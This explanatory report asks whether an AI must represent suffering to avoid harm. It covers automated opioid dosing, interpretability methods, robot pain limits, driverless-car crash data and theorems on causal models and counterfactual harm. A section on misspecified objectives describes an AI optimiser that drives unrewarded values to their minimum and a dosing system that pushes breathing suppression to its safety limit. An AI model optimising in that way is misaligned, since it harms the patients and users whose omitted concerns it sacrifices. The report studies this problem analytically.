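# Must an AI Represent Suffering to Avoid Causing It Reliably?

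## What it means to represent suffering and to avoid harm reliably

AI safety researchers disagree about what a system needs inside it to avoid hurting or killing people and animals. Engineers usually work with behavioural proxies, or measurable stand-ins for harm. For example, a robot arm stops when the force on it passes a limit, and a chatbot refuses requests that resemble those its developers trained it to refuse. Some people think sufficiently good proxies are enough. Others think the system must represent pain and death internally, and that this representation must weigh against actions that lead to them. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because people use "represent" in several senses.

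One example that can separate these senses is an AI system that sets painkiller doses for hospital patients who cannot speak. Too little opioid leaves a patient in pain, and too much can stop their breathing. Human staff find the right dose hard to judge. *Strategies for a Rational Use of Opioids in Critical Care Settings* (Misseri, Piattoli and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 75% of patients who spend more than a day in intensive care get too much or too little sedation.

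A simple system of this kind already exists. Hureau, Caillau and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, tested a program that adjusts the opioid remifentanil during burn surgery under general anaesthesia. A monitor uses small variations in the time between heartbeats to compute an index from 0 to 100, a surrogate for the balance between surgical stress and pain relief. The program raises the infusion when the average index falls below 50 and lowers it above 75. Safety rules override these adjustments and stop the infusion if systolic blood pressure drops below 80 mmHg or the heart rate below 45. In a randomised trial with 52 patients, the program used about 18% less opioid than anaesthetists who adjusted the dose by hand, and the team reported no safety problems. However, staff had to add a dose themselves in 9 of the 26 automated operations.

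### Five senses of "represent suffering"

The simplest dosing system would follow a dose limit and contain no information about pain, like a pump that never delivers more than a fixed amount per hour. Hardly anyone would say that such a pump represents suffering, though it may well prevent some deaths.

A system can also encode signs of pain. The program in the burn trial uses heartbeats, and PainChek, a smartphone tool that *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* assessed on people with dementia, partly uses faces. But signs of pain have other causes. *Variations of nociception level (NOL®) measurements during robot-assisted laparoscopic prostatectomy* reports that blood pressure and heart rate also shift with blood loss, the patient's position on the table and drugs such as beta-blockers. A system that encodes only the sign cannot distinguish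 these effects from a change in pain.

A more capable system would model the pain itself as a state that an incision causes, that an opioid relieves, and that usually raises the heart rate. If the patient's chart listed a beta-blocker, the system could discount a normal heart rate as evidence that the patient was not in pain.

Even a good causal model of pain may not affect how the system treats the patient. A hospital could use one just to forecast its spending on painkillers. The model steers the system away from causing pain only if predicted pain lowers the score of the doses that would lead to it. A representation that lowers scores in this way has negative valence, where valence means the goodness or badness attached to a state.

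Finally, the system might feel distress at the patient's pain or have painful states of its own. That is a claim about conscious experience, and none of the other descriptions entails it.

Academic fields differ over where in this range representation begins. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort existing views into three levels. On the loosest view, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter view also requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use, and the strictest requires that the system actually use it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criteria, which require information, use and the possibility of error. The possibility of error is a helpful test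 for the dosing system. If the index reads 60 while the patient is in agony, it is right about heartbeats and wrong about pain, so whether it has made a mistake depends on which of the two it represents. A workable definition between the extremes is that a representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system can use in its processing. Experiments can then test whether the system does use it.

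### Pain, suffering, death and harm

The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience that goes with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles one that does. Doctors distinguish it from nociception, the process by which nerves detect damaging stimuli and pass the signal on. Under general anaesthesia, nociception continues but the patient normally feels nothing. The index in the burn trial therefore measures nociception at best.

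Suffering is harder to define. Svenaeus (2026), in *The importance of enworlded selfhood for understanding chronic pain-related suffering*, traces much of the medical literature to the physician Eric Cassell, who defined suffering as severe distress at events that threaten the intactness of the person. Critics object that such definitions leave out animals and small children, who have no life story to threaten. Some of them propose that pain can also overwhelm a "minimal self", the bare sense that an experience is one's own, which needs no language. Because the question here covers animals, this report uses the broader reading, in which suffering is an intense or lasting bad experience that the one having it wants to end. Pain does not always amount to suffering. *Associations of suffering with facets of health and well-being among working adults* cites a study in which nearly a fifth of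 emergency patients with a high level of pain said they were not suffering.

AI researchers sometimes use these words differently. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) look for "pain" in language models, by which they mean a state that is typically aversive and that drives avoidance. They leave open whether the state is experienced, and they avoid the word "suffering" because it plausibly presupposes consciousness.

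Death is easier to define. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) describes dying as the loss of an organism's capacity to sustain itself through its vital activities. The dominant account of harm is comparative. In Hanna's version, from *Harm* (2015), an event harms someone overall if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, a criterion that a later section defines formally. Adam Wingårdh argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that in most ordinary cases there is no fact about whether the victim would have been better off. The comparative account is still good enough to show that pain, death and harm are distinct.

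Killing someone painlessly can still harm them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Hilda, who dies without pain at 25 and would otherwise have had 25 good years followed by five bad ones. Her death makes her life as a whole worse. Epicurus would have disagreed, since he held that everything good and bad lies in sensation. But a dosing system that followed his view and counted only pain would rate an overdose that stops a sleeping patient's breathing as an excellent result, because it causes no pain. The burn-surgery program avoids this with rules on blood pressure and heart rate that are separate from its pain index. If a system needs an internal representation of what it must avoid, it therefore needs one of death as well as one of suffering.

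A system that simply minimised pain would mishandle both painless injuries and painful treatments that help the patient. Painless injury is common in hospitals, where a patient with a numbed leg can develop a pressure sore and not notice. A dentist's drill hurts, but it can spare the patient months of toothache. When the burn-surgery program stops the opioid because blood pressure has collapsed, it allows a stronger stress response to protect the patient's life.

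### What counts as reliable

A system avoids harm reliably if it does so in new situations as well as in those it was trained or tested on. A good average test result is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because the failures may be concentrated in one group. Suppose a dosing system treats 99% of its test patients well. If the other 1% are scattered at random, the system may be safer than a tired doctor. But if they are exactly the patients with pacemakers, it will fail often in a cardiac ward, where such patients are common. Moving from the test population to the cardiac ward is a distribution shift, a change in environment that makes the situations a system encounters differ from those it was trained on.

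The pacemaker is a realistic worry. Hureau and colleagues excluded patients with pacemakers, abnormal heart rhythms or known disorders of the autonomic nervous system, presumably because variation between heartbeats is a poor guide in such people. Their good results are therefore not evidence of what the program would do with these patients.

Face-reading systems have a similar gap. Intensive-care doctors sometimes give drugs that paralyse the muscles, and a paralysed patient cannot grimace. *Nociception level index variations in ICU* reports that painful stimuli still raised an index of nociception in deeply sedated patients who had been given such drugs. A system that relied on facial expression alone would miss this response.

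Published accuracy figures may not show how well a model handles unfamiliar cases. *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management*, a review, reports that one model that grades pain from face images averaged 90% accuracy on a test set. Another model, tested only on people whose faces it had not seen in training, reached 73.2% on what should be an easier task, distinguishing no pain from the most intense pain. The models used different methods, so the gap can't be attributed to new faces alone, but the second figure is closer to what a hospital would need to know.

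### How researchers look inside a neural network

Researchers often can't tell from a system's behaviour alone which sense of "represent" fits it, so they study its activations, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes at each layer as it processes an input. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A concept such as pain may vary along a line in that space, called a direction.

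The commonest way to find a direction is to subtract averages. Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 200 sentences, some about painful situations and some about controls such as fear, anger or neutral events. They ran them through 25 language models and computed, at each layer,

*direction = average activation for pain sentences − average activation for control sentences*

After removing components along which the control sentences varied widely, they could score any new sentence by how far its activation lay along the direction. The choice of controls matters because the direction also reflects any other differences between the two sets. To check whether theirs tracked injury more than pain, they scored sentences about injuries in which the person feels nothing. These scored lower than the pain sentences but higher than the other controls, so the direction partly tracked injury as well.

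A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, fits a logistic regression to 70% of the labelled examples and scores it on the remaining 30%. A high score shows that an outside observer can decode the information from the activations, but the model itself may never use it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Decodability is Not Causality* with a probe for truthfulness. They split a model's activations into many features and deleted some of them. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

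Researchers test for causes by intervening on the model. In steering, they add a direction to the activations while the model runs and observe what changes. In ablation, they remove the direction, or some component of the model, and check whether normal behaviour continues. The two methods can give opposite results, even though they seem to test the same thing.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, tested the effects of both steering along a direction and removing it. Their models moved through a text maze in which an unavoidable wind carried them onto a tile worth plus or minus 15 points, sometimes with a warning three steps beforehand. From the activations after the wind, the team extracted a direction for good versus bad outcomes. Steering the main model along this direction, by about as much as a real warning would shift the activations, changed 3.8% of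 its moves, while random directions of equal size changed at most 1%. But a real warning of a bad outcome changed about 41% of moves, and removing the direction only reduced the difference between good-news and bad-news behaviour from 0.313 to 0.303. The direction could therefore influence behaviour, but at the places tested, the model's ordinary reaction to bad news hardly depended on it. That dependence increased somewhat after reinforcement learning on mazes, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes. Removal at three layers then shrank the difference by 19%, compared with 2% before.

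Ablation tests reliable avoidance better than steering does, because a representation of the patient's pain that affects a language model's choices only when a researcher amplifies it does not protect the patient. But an ablation that changes nothing is weaker evidence than one that changes the model's choices, since the model may store the same information in several places. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that removing the direction for the language a model writes in can strongly affect its output but never completely erases the information. Steering can also fail for technical reasons. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a preliminary check that steering worked at all changed none of 400 answers, and the researchers rightly drew no causal conclusion from it.

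None of these methods detects feeling. At most they can show that a system represents pain and that the representation affects what it does.

### Four positions

Some people hold that well-chosen behavioural proxies, backed by testing and human oversight, are enough for a system to avoid harm reliably, whatever it represents. Others hold that proxies will fail in conditions unlike those the system was trained on, unless it models harm, including death, and counts that harm against its actions. A more demanding view is that only a system that can itself suffer will reliably avoid making others suffer. Some also warn that representing suffering adds a danger, because the capacity that lets a system avoid causing pain could also let it, or whoever controls it, cause pain deliberately.

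## The case that behavioural proxies are enough

People who think that proxies are enough usually expect designers to find out what hurts, injures and kills people, and to turn the results into limits. The machine only has to stay within the limits, and needs no information about why they are there. This is practical because an engineer can read a force limit, test whether a machine stays within it, and correct the limit if it proves wrong. It is much harder to do the same with whatever concept of pain a neural network may have learned.

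### Pain limits for industrial robots

Factories provide a well-developed example. Some industrial robots now work beside people without a fence, so an arm will eventually bump into someone or trap a hand. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, that limits how hard such a robot may press or hit. In 2025 ISO moved most of this material into ISO 10218-2, its main standard for robot installations. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that the limits did not change. The limits are in an annex that is formally only informative, meaning not binding, but the main text refers to them, and installers must now measure the forces and pressures of contact, as Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*.

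The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz, funded by DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance. According to DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, the researchers tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, including 40 metalworkers, at 29 places on the body. In the procedure described in DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, a machine pushed a rounded plunger, 14 mm square, against the skin with steadily increasing force, and the participant pressed a button when the pressure became painful. Thresholds varied by person and by body part. At the chewing muscle, the median was 15 newtons (N), about the weight of a large bottle of water, and the middle 80% of participants ranged from 9 to 26 N. At the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 N.

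DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) lists the limits that ISO adopted. These four apply when the robot has trapped a body part:

| Place on the body | Pressure limit (N/cm²) | Force limit (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 110 | 65 |
| Abdominal muscle | 140 | 110 |
| Forearm muscle | 180 | 160 |
| Palm | 260 | 140 |

A robot fails if it exceeds either limit. The pressure limit protects people from sharp edges, and the force limit protects them from large or padded parts, which could damage deeper tissue or knock someone over without much pressure at any one point. Both limits double for a brief impact where the body part can recoil, except on the skull, forehead and face.

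The limits are less cautious than the phrase "pain threshold" suggests. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* describes the specification as aiming to allow no stress beyond the onset of pain. But each pressure limit is the third quartile of the thresholds in the Mainz experiment, so about three quarters of the participants would have felt some pain at that pressure. The pain would have been slight, so this is not a serious fault, but someone still had to decide how much pain was acceptable and for how many people.

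The force limits, by contrast, come from a review of 180 publications and aim to keep any injury below the lowest grade on a standard injury scale. Researchers can't ethically injure volunteers to find out where injury begins, but they can measure pain and use it as a proxy. Pain normally starts at lower pressures than injury does, so a limit near the pain threshold should prevent injury as well. The Mainz results support this, with only 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements.

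Engineers then have to turn the limits into something a robot can control before it hits anyone, usually its speed. Zanella and colleagues treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the soft tissue. At the moment of greatest compression both masses move at the same speed, and the kinetic energy lost so far is stored in the spring. Setting that energy equal to what the spring holds at the force limit gives

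*v = (F / √k) × √(1/m₁ + 1/m₂)*

where *v* is the highest permissible speed, *F* the force limit, *k* the stiffness of the tissue, and *m₁* and *m₂* the effective masses of the robot and the body part.

For a forearm, the specification uses an effective mass of 2 kg, and DGUV gives a stiffness of 40 N/mm. The force limit for a brief impact is 320 N, so a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg may hit the forearm at about 1.2 metres per second. If the contact is an edge with an area of half a square centimetre, the pressure limit allows only 180 N, and the permitted speed falls to about 0.7 metres per second. The controller needs the robot's speed and position to apply these limits, but it doesn't have to distinguish a forearm from an inanimate object.

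The calculation can go wrong because the specification estimates the robot's effective mass as half its moving mass plus its load. Zanella and colleagues note that this estimate is often too cautious, but that it is too low in some poses. The robot may then move faster than the pain limit allows.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

Driverless cars have a long enough record to compare with human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, has published figures for the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. The cars had about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance. They had about 183 crashes with any reported injury, 82% fewer than the expected 1,024. Seven crashes injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93.

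The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts the benchmark to reflect where in each city its cars drive most. It also raises the benchmark for the any-injury category, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

Waymo did this analysis itself and acknowledges that no perfect like-for-like comparison exists. Three serious crashes are also too few to estimate deaths separately. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are also concerned that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found a smaller but still large difference. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes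 per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. The advantage may vary by place, since Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception, although Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there.

Even after a large allowance for these problems, the cars very probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. This counts against the view that safety requires the capacity to suffer. Human drivers can suffer, and they know what a car does to a pedestrian. They still crash, often because they are tired, drunk or looking at a phone, and knowing the harm a crash would do doesn't help them much if they haven't seen the pedestrian.

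However, the crash figures support a narrower claim than "no representation needed". A driverless car has to detect pedestrians and predict where they will walk, so it uses far more information about people than a force limit does. It could treat a pedestrian as an object it must not touch, without representing pain, but we can't tell from crash rates whether it does.

### Brooks on representation and Neely on feeling

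The roboticist Rodney Brooks went further and questioned whether intelligent behaviour needs internal models at all. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarises his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation" as arguing that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from a continuous loop of sensing and acting. A stored model may be incomplete or out of date, whereas a robot that keeps checking its sensors responds to what is there now. The lowest control layer of one of Brooks's robots stopped it when its sonar indicated an imminent collision and moved it away from anything that approached. Such a robot avoids hitting people without having to distinguish them from walls.

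Behavioural proxies work when the sensors detect a danger before it does damage, as they can when a robot arm moves towards a hand. With a painkiller they often can't, because a patient's breathing may still look normal when the system gives too large a dose. A system that reacts only to current readings would have to notice the decline in time to reverse it. The argument is therefore strongest for agents with only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of such agents need not encode a predictive model of their environment.

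Unlike Brooks's robots, a trained system may represent harm even if its engineer left such a representation out of the design. Richens and colleagues agree that agents built without an explicit model have done well across a wide range of tasks, but they cite growing evidence that such agents learn implicit models during training.

The philosopher Erica Neely argues that an ethical machine would not need to feel anything. She does so in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), in which eight researchers reply to two critics of machine ethics. The critics had written that calling a machine moral invites its users to believe that it cares about them or has feelings. Neely replies that most ethical theories do not depend on the agent's feelings. Utilitarianism requires an agent to maximise utility, and virtue ethics requires it to cultivate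 certain traits. Kantian ethics seems to her to fit AI especially well, because it applies to all rational beings and requires them to act only in ways that every rational being could adopt. A machine that was rational in the relevant sense could be a Kantian agent whether or not it could feel.

Neely's argument is plausible, but it counts only against the view that a machine must be able to suffer. It leaves open whether the machine must represent suffering, because a Kantian machine with a duty not to injure people would still have to work out which of its actions would injure them. Susan and Michael Anderson, who contributed to the same paper, do not want robots to have emotions, since emotions often lead people to behave badly, but they insist that an ethical robot must recognise the feelings of the people it deals with. Neely's argument also assumes a machine that can reason about moral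 principles, which is much more than a controller with a speed limit can do. Kant thought that we have direct duties only to rational beings, so a machine that followed him strictly would need some other reason to avoid hurting a dog.

### What the successes have in common

The robots and the cars do narrow jobs in places that people have prepared for them. The revised robot standard (ISO, 2025) excludes from its scope medical uses, household products, and any place open to the public or to non-working adults. It also avoids the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only a complete application can be safe for collaboration. An arm that is harmless with a padded gripper may be dangerous with a knife.

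The relevant harm is also easy to measure. It nearly always involves physical contact, which instruments can record as it happens and investigators can count afterwards, so people can find and correct mistakes. DGUV calls for yearly inspections, and for new measurements when a robot's program changes or its joints wear. The limits can also be revised. A later DGUV-funded project used a pendulum and a plunger to test impacts and pinching on over 100 people, and DGUV's final report proposes replacing the present limits with the results.

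The robot's safety still seems to depend partly on a representation of suffering, but one held by its designers. The volunteers in Mainz felt pain, the researchers recorded when it began, and a committee decided how much of it a robot may cause. The robot received only a number. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, describes this arrangement in general terms. A care robot can follow rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x", which its programmers derive from ethical principles that appear nowhere in its program.

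A defender of proxies can accept this, because the view allows for designers who understand suffering. Their understanding does have to cover the situations that the machine will meet. They set the limits before the robot started work, using healthy volunteers, and DGUV warns that the results do not readily transfer to sick people. Suppose a worker comes in with a fresh burn on one forearm. A human colleague would see the bandage and take care, but the robot may still press on the arm with up to 160 N unless someone changes the setting.

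In a factory, someone will probably foresee the situations in which a machine could cause harm. Rosas doubts that rules written in advance would be enough for machines that learn and act in every domain, and Neely doubts that people could keep such machines safe by restricting where they operate. Developers who train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests are already trying a similar division of labour between people and machines in a much wider domain, where they cannot list the situations beforehand.

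The method also requires a way to measure the harm. The Mainz participants could press a button when the pain began. A pig can't do that, and neither can an intensive-care patient who is unable to communicate, so designers have to rely on indirect and less certain signs of their pain.

When a robot squeezes a hand, pain comes before injury, but some dangers, such as an opioid overdose, can be painless. Designers can add a separate limit for such a danger, but only once they know of it. Proxies are therefore enough only if designers learn of each such problem before it does serious damage. They have a good chance of doing so when failures are frequent, visible and minor, but a much worse one when the first clear sign of a missing limit is a death.

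## The case that a system must model harm and count it as bad

An opioid and a sedative can each be safe alone but stop a patient's breathing when taken together. A dosing system with a separate limit for each drug would allow the combination unless its designers had thought of it. A system that predicted the patient's breathing, and gave a low score to any dose likely to stop it, could avoid this overdose without a rule against combining the two drugs.

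On the functional view, reliably avoiding harm generally depends on modelling harm and counting it against actions, not on feeling anything. Several theorems bear on this view, but they give stronger support to the need for a model than to the need to count harm as bad.

### Why robust agents need causal models

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, asked what an agent must have learned if it performs well under many distribution shifts. Their agent makes a decision and receives a utility, a score that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Its regret is the gap between its expected utility and the highest expected utility possible. They treat a shift as an intervention on the world, such as a hospital giving beta-blockers to every patient on a ward. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain.

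According to their Theorem 1, if the agent chooses optimally under every such shift, its choices determine a causal model of everything that affects its utility. The model is a graph showing which variables directly influence which, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as an environment where some variable changes the spread of outcomes but never the average. Theorem 2 extends the result to agents with a small regret, whose choices determine an approximate model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may leave out weak causal links.

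An example adapted from Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025) shows how choices can reveal a probability. Suppose a system's only task is to judge whether each silent patient is in pain, and it scores a point for each correct judgement. Of the patients who have just had surgery, 70% are in pain. An observer tells the system that a share *q* of the ward has just had surgery and that the rest have a complete nerve block and feel nothing, but not which patients are which. Answering "pain" for everyone scores 0.7*q* per patient on average, and answering "no pain" scores 0.3*q* + (1 − *q*). These are equal when *q* is 5/7, so an optimal system switches from "no pain" to "pain" when the share of surgical patients passes about 71%. The observer can calculate the 70% from that switching point without looking inside the system.

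Other mixtures reveal other parts of the model. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that the agent has to account for the direct causes of its utility, then the causes of those causes, and so on.

A system that judged pain well on every ward would therefore have to know a good deal about pain. To allow for both beta-blockers and paralysing drugs, for example, it would have to have learned that pain causes a fast pulse and a grimace, and that these drugs interrupt those effects. Richens and Everitt give a similar example of a doctor who ranks patients by risk and moves to a ward where everyone has received an unfamiliar treatment.

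However, the theorems make the very demanding assumption that the agent copes with interventions on every variable in the environment, in every combination and mixture. There are four ways to map the values of a yes-or-no variable onto yes and no, so ten such variables allow more than a million combinations before any mixing. No real system has passed such a test. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still have learned some causal knowledge, but their theorems do not show how much, or whether it would include the causes of pain.

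The theorems support the claim that a causal model can be decoded from an agent's behaviour, which is weaker than the claim that the system contains a representation of pain. Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. An observer who could question the agent about enough shifts in its environment could reconstruct the model from its answers. A huge lookup table with the right answer for every ward would also allow this, though no entry would stand for pain. The theorems do not show where in a neural network an interpretability researcher should look, or whether there is a single direction to find.

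### Actions that change the patient

Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision does not affect its utility by changing the environment. Judging whether a patient is in pain satisfies this assumption, because the judgement does not change the patient. Giving an opioid violates it, because the drug changes the patient's breathing, which determines how well the patient does. Nearly all harm happens through such changes to the environment. The theorems therefore apply to a system that monitors pain, but not directly to one that treats it. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases, because the assumption mainly simplifies their proofs.

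Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved that the result extends to mediation, where an action affects utility by changing the environment. They also applied it to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the world, as it would when caring for a patient over several days.

According to the workshop version of their work, the method assumes that the agent is optimal and that the observer already knows which variables the action directly affects, and with what probabilities. Suppose a dose changes the concentration of opioid in the blood, the concentration affects breathing, and breathing affects survival. The method takes the effect of the dose on the concentration as given and infers the rest from the agent's choices. This is still a substantial result, because the inferred part includes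 the link between the drug and death. But the agent's choices alone do not show that it knows the immediate effects of its actions.

### Long-term goals and rare events

A hospital might instead want a system that can pursue many different goals in one unchanging environment. Richens and colleagues studied this case in their 2025 paper on world models. They consider goals that consist of up to *n* sub-goals, such as bringing a patient's pain down, then reducing the dose, then removing the breathing tube. An agent has a failure rate of at most *δ* if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. They prove that an observer can extract from its policy an estimate of the probability *p* that a given action leads from one state to another, with

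*error ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]*

The estimate improves as the agent gets better or handles longer goals. If an agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to 50 sub-goals, the estimate for an event with a probability of one half is off by at most 0.11.

The bound is much less reassuring for rare events. If a dose stops a patient's breathing once in a thousand times, the same agent's error can be as large as 0.0067, nearly seven times the true probability. The agent could treat the event as impossible and stay within the bound. To guarantee an error smaller than the probability, it would have to manage goals with more than 2,200 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues point out that imperfect agents need to learn only the more common transitions. An agent may know more than the bound guarantees, but its competence alone would not assure a developer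 that it had learned about a rare cause of death.

Another difficulty is that the theorem assumes some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, but no action can bring a dead patient back to life. Treating the arrival of the next patient as a return to the starting state would satisfy the assumption, but it would also treat death as reversible.

The bound disappears for agents with only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that such agents need no model by constructing an agent that is optimal for every immediate goal whatever the transition probabilities are, so its choices reveal nothing about those probabilities. A system that adjusts an infusion to correct the current reading may be close to this case, but a system that plans a patient's treatment for a week is not.

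In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate world models from trained agents, even though each agent failed completely at some goals. This supports the claim that competent agents learn models, but it also shows that a good model does not make an agent reliable, since the agent could still make errors in planning, for example. They also stress that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

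Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, come closer to a claim about internal states. In their setting nobody tells the agent what has changed, so it must learn this from experience and store it in memory. For example, two patients may have identical readings, though one has taken opioids for years and needs a dose that would kill the other. If the chart is missing, the system can distinguish them only by how they responded to earlier doses. Yamin and colleagues prove that a system which does nearly as well as possible with both kinds of patient must be in different memory states when it treats them. Because the system acts only on its memory and its goal, the difference in memory also affects at least this choice.

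An agent does "nearly as well as possible" here if, ignoring the discounting of later rewards, its expected loss is less than half the chance of reaching the situation multiplied by the penalty for acting wrongly there. Suppose 1% of patients reach the point where the doses differ. If the penalty for a wrong dose is 1,000 points, any system with an expected loss below 5 points must distinguish the patients. If the penalty is only 10 points, the threshold falls to 0.05, and a system could ignore the difference and lose a tenth of a point on average. The penalty for death therefore affects how much a competent system must learn about it, so a designer who wants the system to model a rare cause of death has to penalize that death heavily.

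### Why a model is not enough

A causal model does not itself count any outcome as good or bad. A hospital, for example, could model patients' pain only to forecast its spending on painkillers. Richens and Everitt prove, as a converse to their main result, that an accurate causal model is enough to find near-optimal policies for any utility function over the same variables, including one that rewards prolonging pain.

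The theorems assume a utility function and show what a robust agent must know about the causes of whatever it values. A robust agent whose utility includes the patient's pain must have learned what causes pain. If its utility includes only an index based on heartbeats, it must have learned what affects the index, and the agent models pain only as one of those causes.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens to things people value when an objective omits them. In its model, the world has several attributes, and people are better off with more of each. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. A robot is given an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to score higher on that objective.

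They prove that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its objective includes, so the process would not have settled. This happens even if the robot has no hostility towards the omitted attribute.

One of the paper's examples is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward it only for revenue and engagement. No attribute can fall below zero, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. If each starts at 5, the total is 20. Optimising revenue and engagement raises each of those two to about 7.1 and reduces the others to zero, so the total falls to about 14.

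The total can fall much further if the omitted attribute has a lower minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can exceed any given amount under a fairly general condition, which is roughly that no attribute can grow or shrink without limit while people's overall utility stays above a fixed level.

A designer might reward a hospital dosing system only for patients' comfort. If a little more opioid always made a patient slightly more comfortable, the system would keep raising the dose and suppress the patient's breathing as far as it could. A separate safety limit on how far breathing can fall might prevent deaths, but the system would tend to keep patients at that limit, where a faulty sensor could be fatal. If the objective also counted suppressed breathing as bad, the system would have a reason to keep patients well above the limit.

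This theorem supports counting harm as bad more directly than the others discussed so far, but it applies only to systems that optimise without stopping. The program in the burn-surgery trial leaves the dose alone while its index is in the target range, so it doesn't keep trading other things for a better reading. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can gain from an incomplete objective if they revise it at intervals, because they then supply the missing concern themselves. Nor does the theorem require the system to have a concept of death, since an accurate measure of breathing, with enough weight in the objective, would protect breathing just as well. The case for giving a system more than measures depends on whether designers can list every attribute that matters and measure each one accurately in new conditions.

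### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

If harm has to count against an action, someone must decide how to calculate it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the comparative account of harm into a formula. They compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. For an action *a*, a context *x* such as the patient's history, and an outcome *y*, the harm is

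*h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}*

Here *ā* is the default action, *y′* is an outcome that might have followed from it, and *U* is the patient's utility. *P(y′ | a, x, y)* is the probability that the default would have led to *y′*, given what actually happened, and the sum runs over all such outcomes. Because of the "max", only cases where the patient would have been better off under the default contribute. A mirror-image formula gives the benefit. The expected benefit minus the expected harm equals the action's expected utility minus the default's.

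Their main example concerns a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both therefore save 80% of patients, but they do so differently. For 100 patients, the expected numbers are:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive only because of the treatment | 30 | 40 |
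| Die only because of the treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Survive in total | 80 | 80 |

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. An agent that maximises survival is indifferent between them, whereas doctors, according to Richens, Beard and Thompson, systematically prefer treatment 1. To reproduce this preference, they subtract a penalty from the utility:

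*V = U − λh*

The number *λ* is the agent's harm aversion. Any positive value makes treatment 1 the better choice.

They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. They prove in Theorem 3 that if the user's true utility depends at least partly on the outcome, and not only on the action, some shift in the outcomes makes maximising that utility strictly harmful. Theorem 4 extends this to "factual" objectives, which depend only on the context, the action and what actually happens. If the agent has at least two alternatives to the default, then for every such objective, some shift makes maximising it strictly harmful, even if the agent retrains after the shift. Maximising *V* is never strictly harmful, but an agent can do that only if it knows the causal model that holds after the shift.

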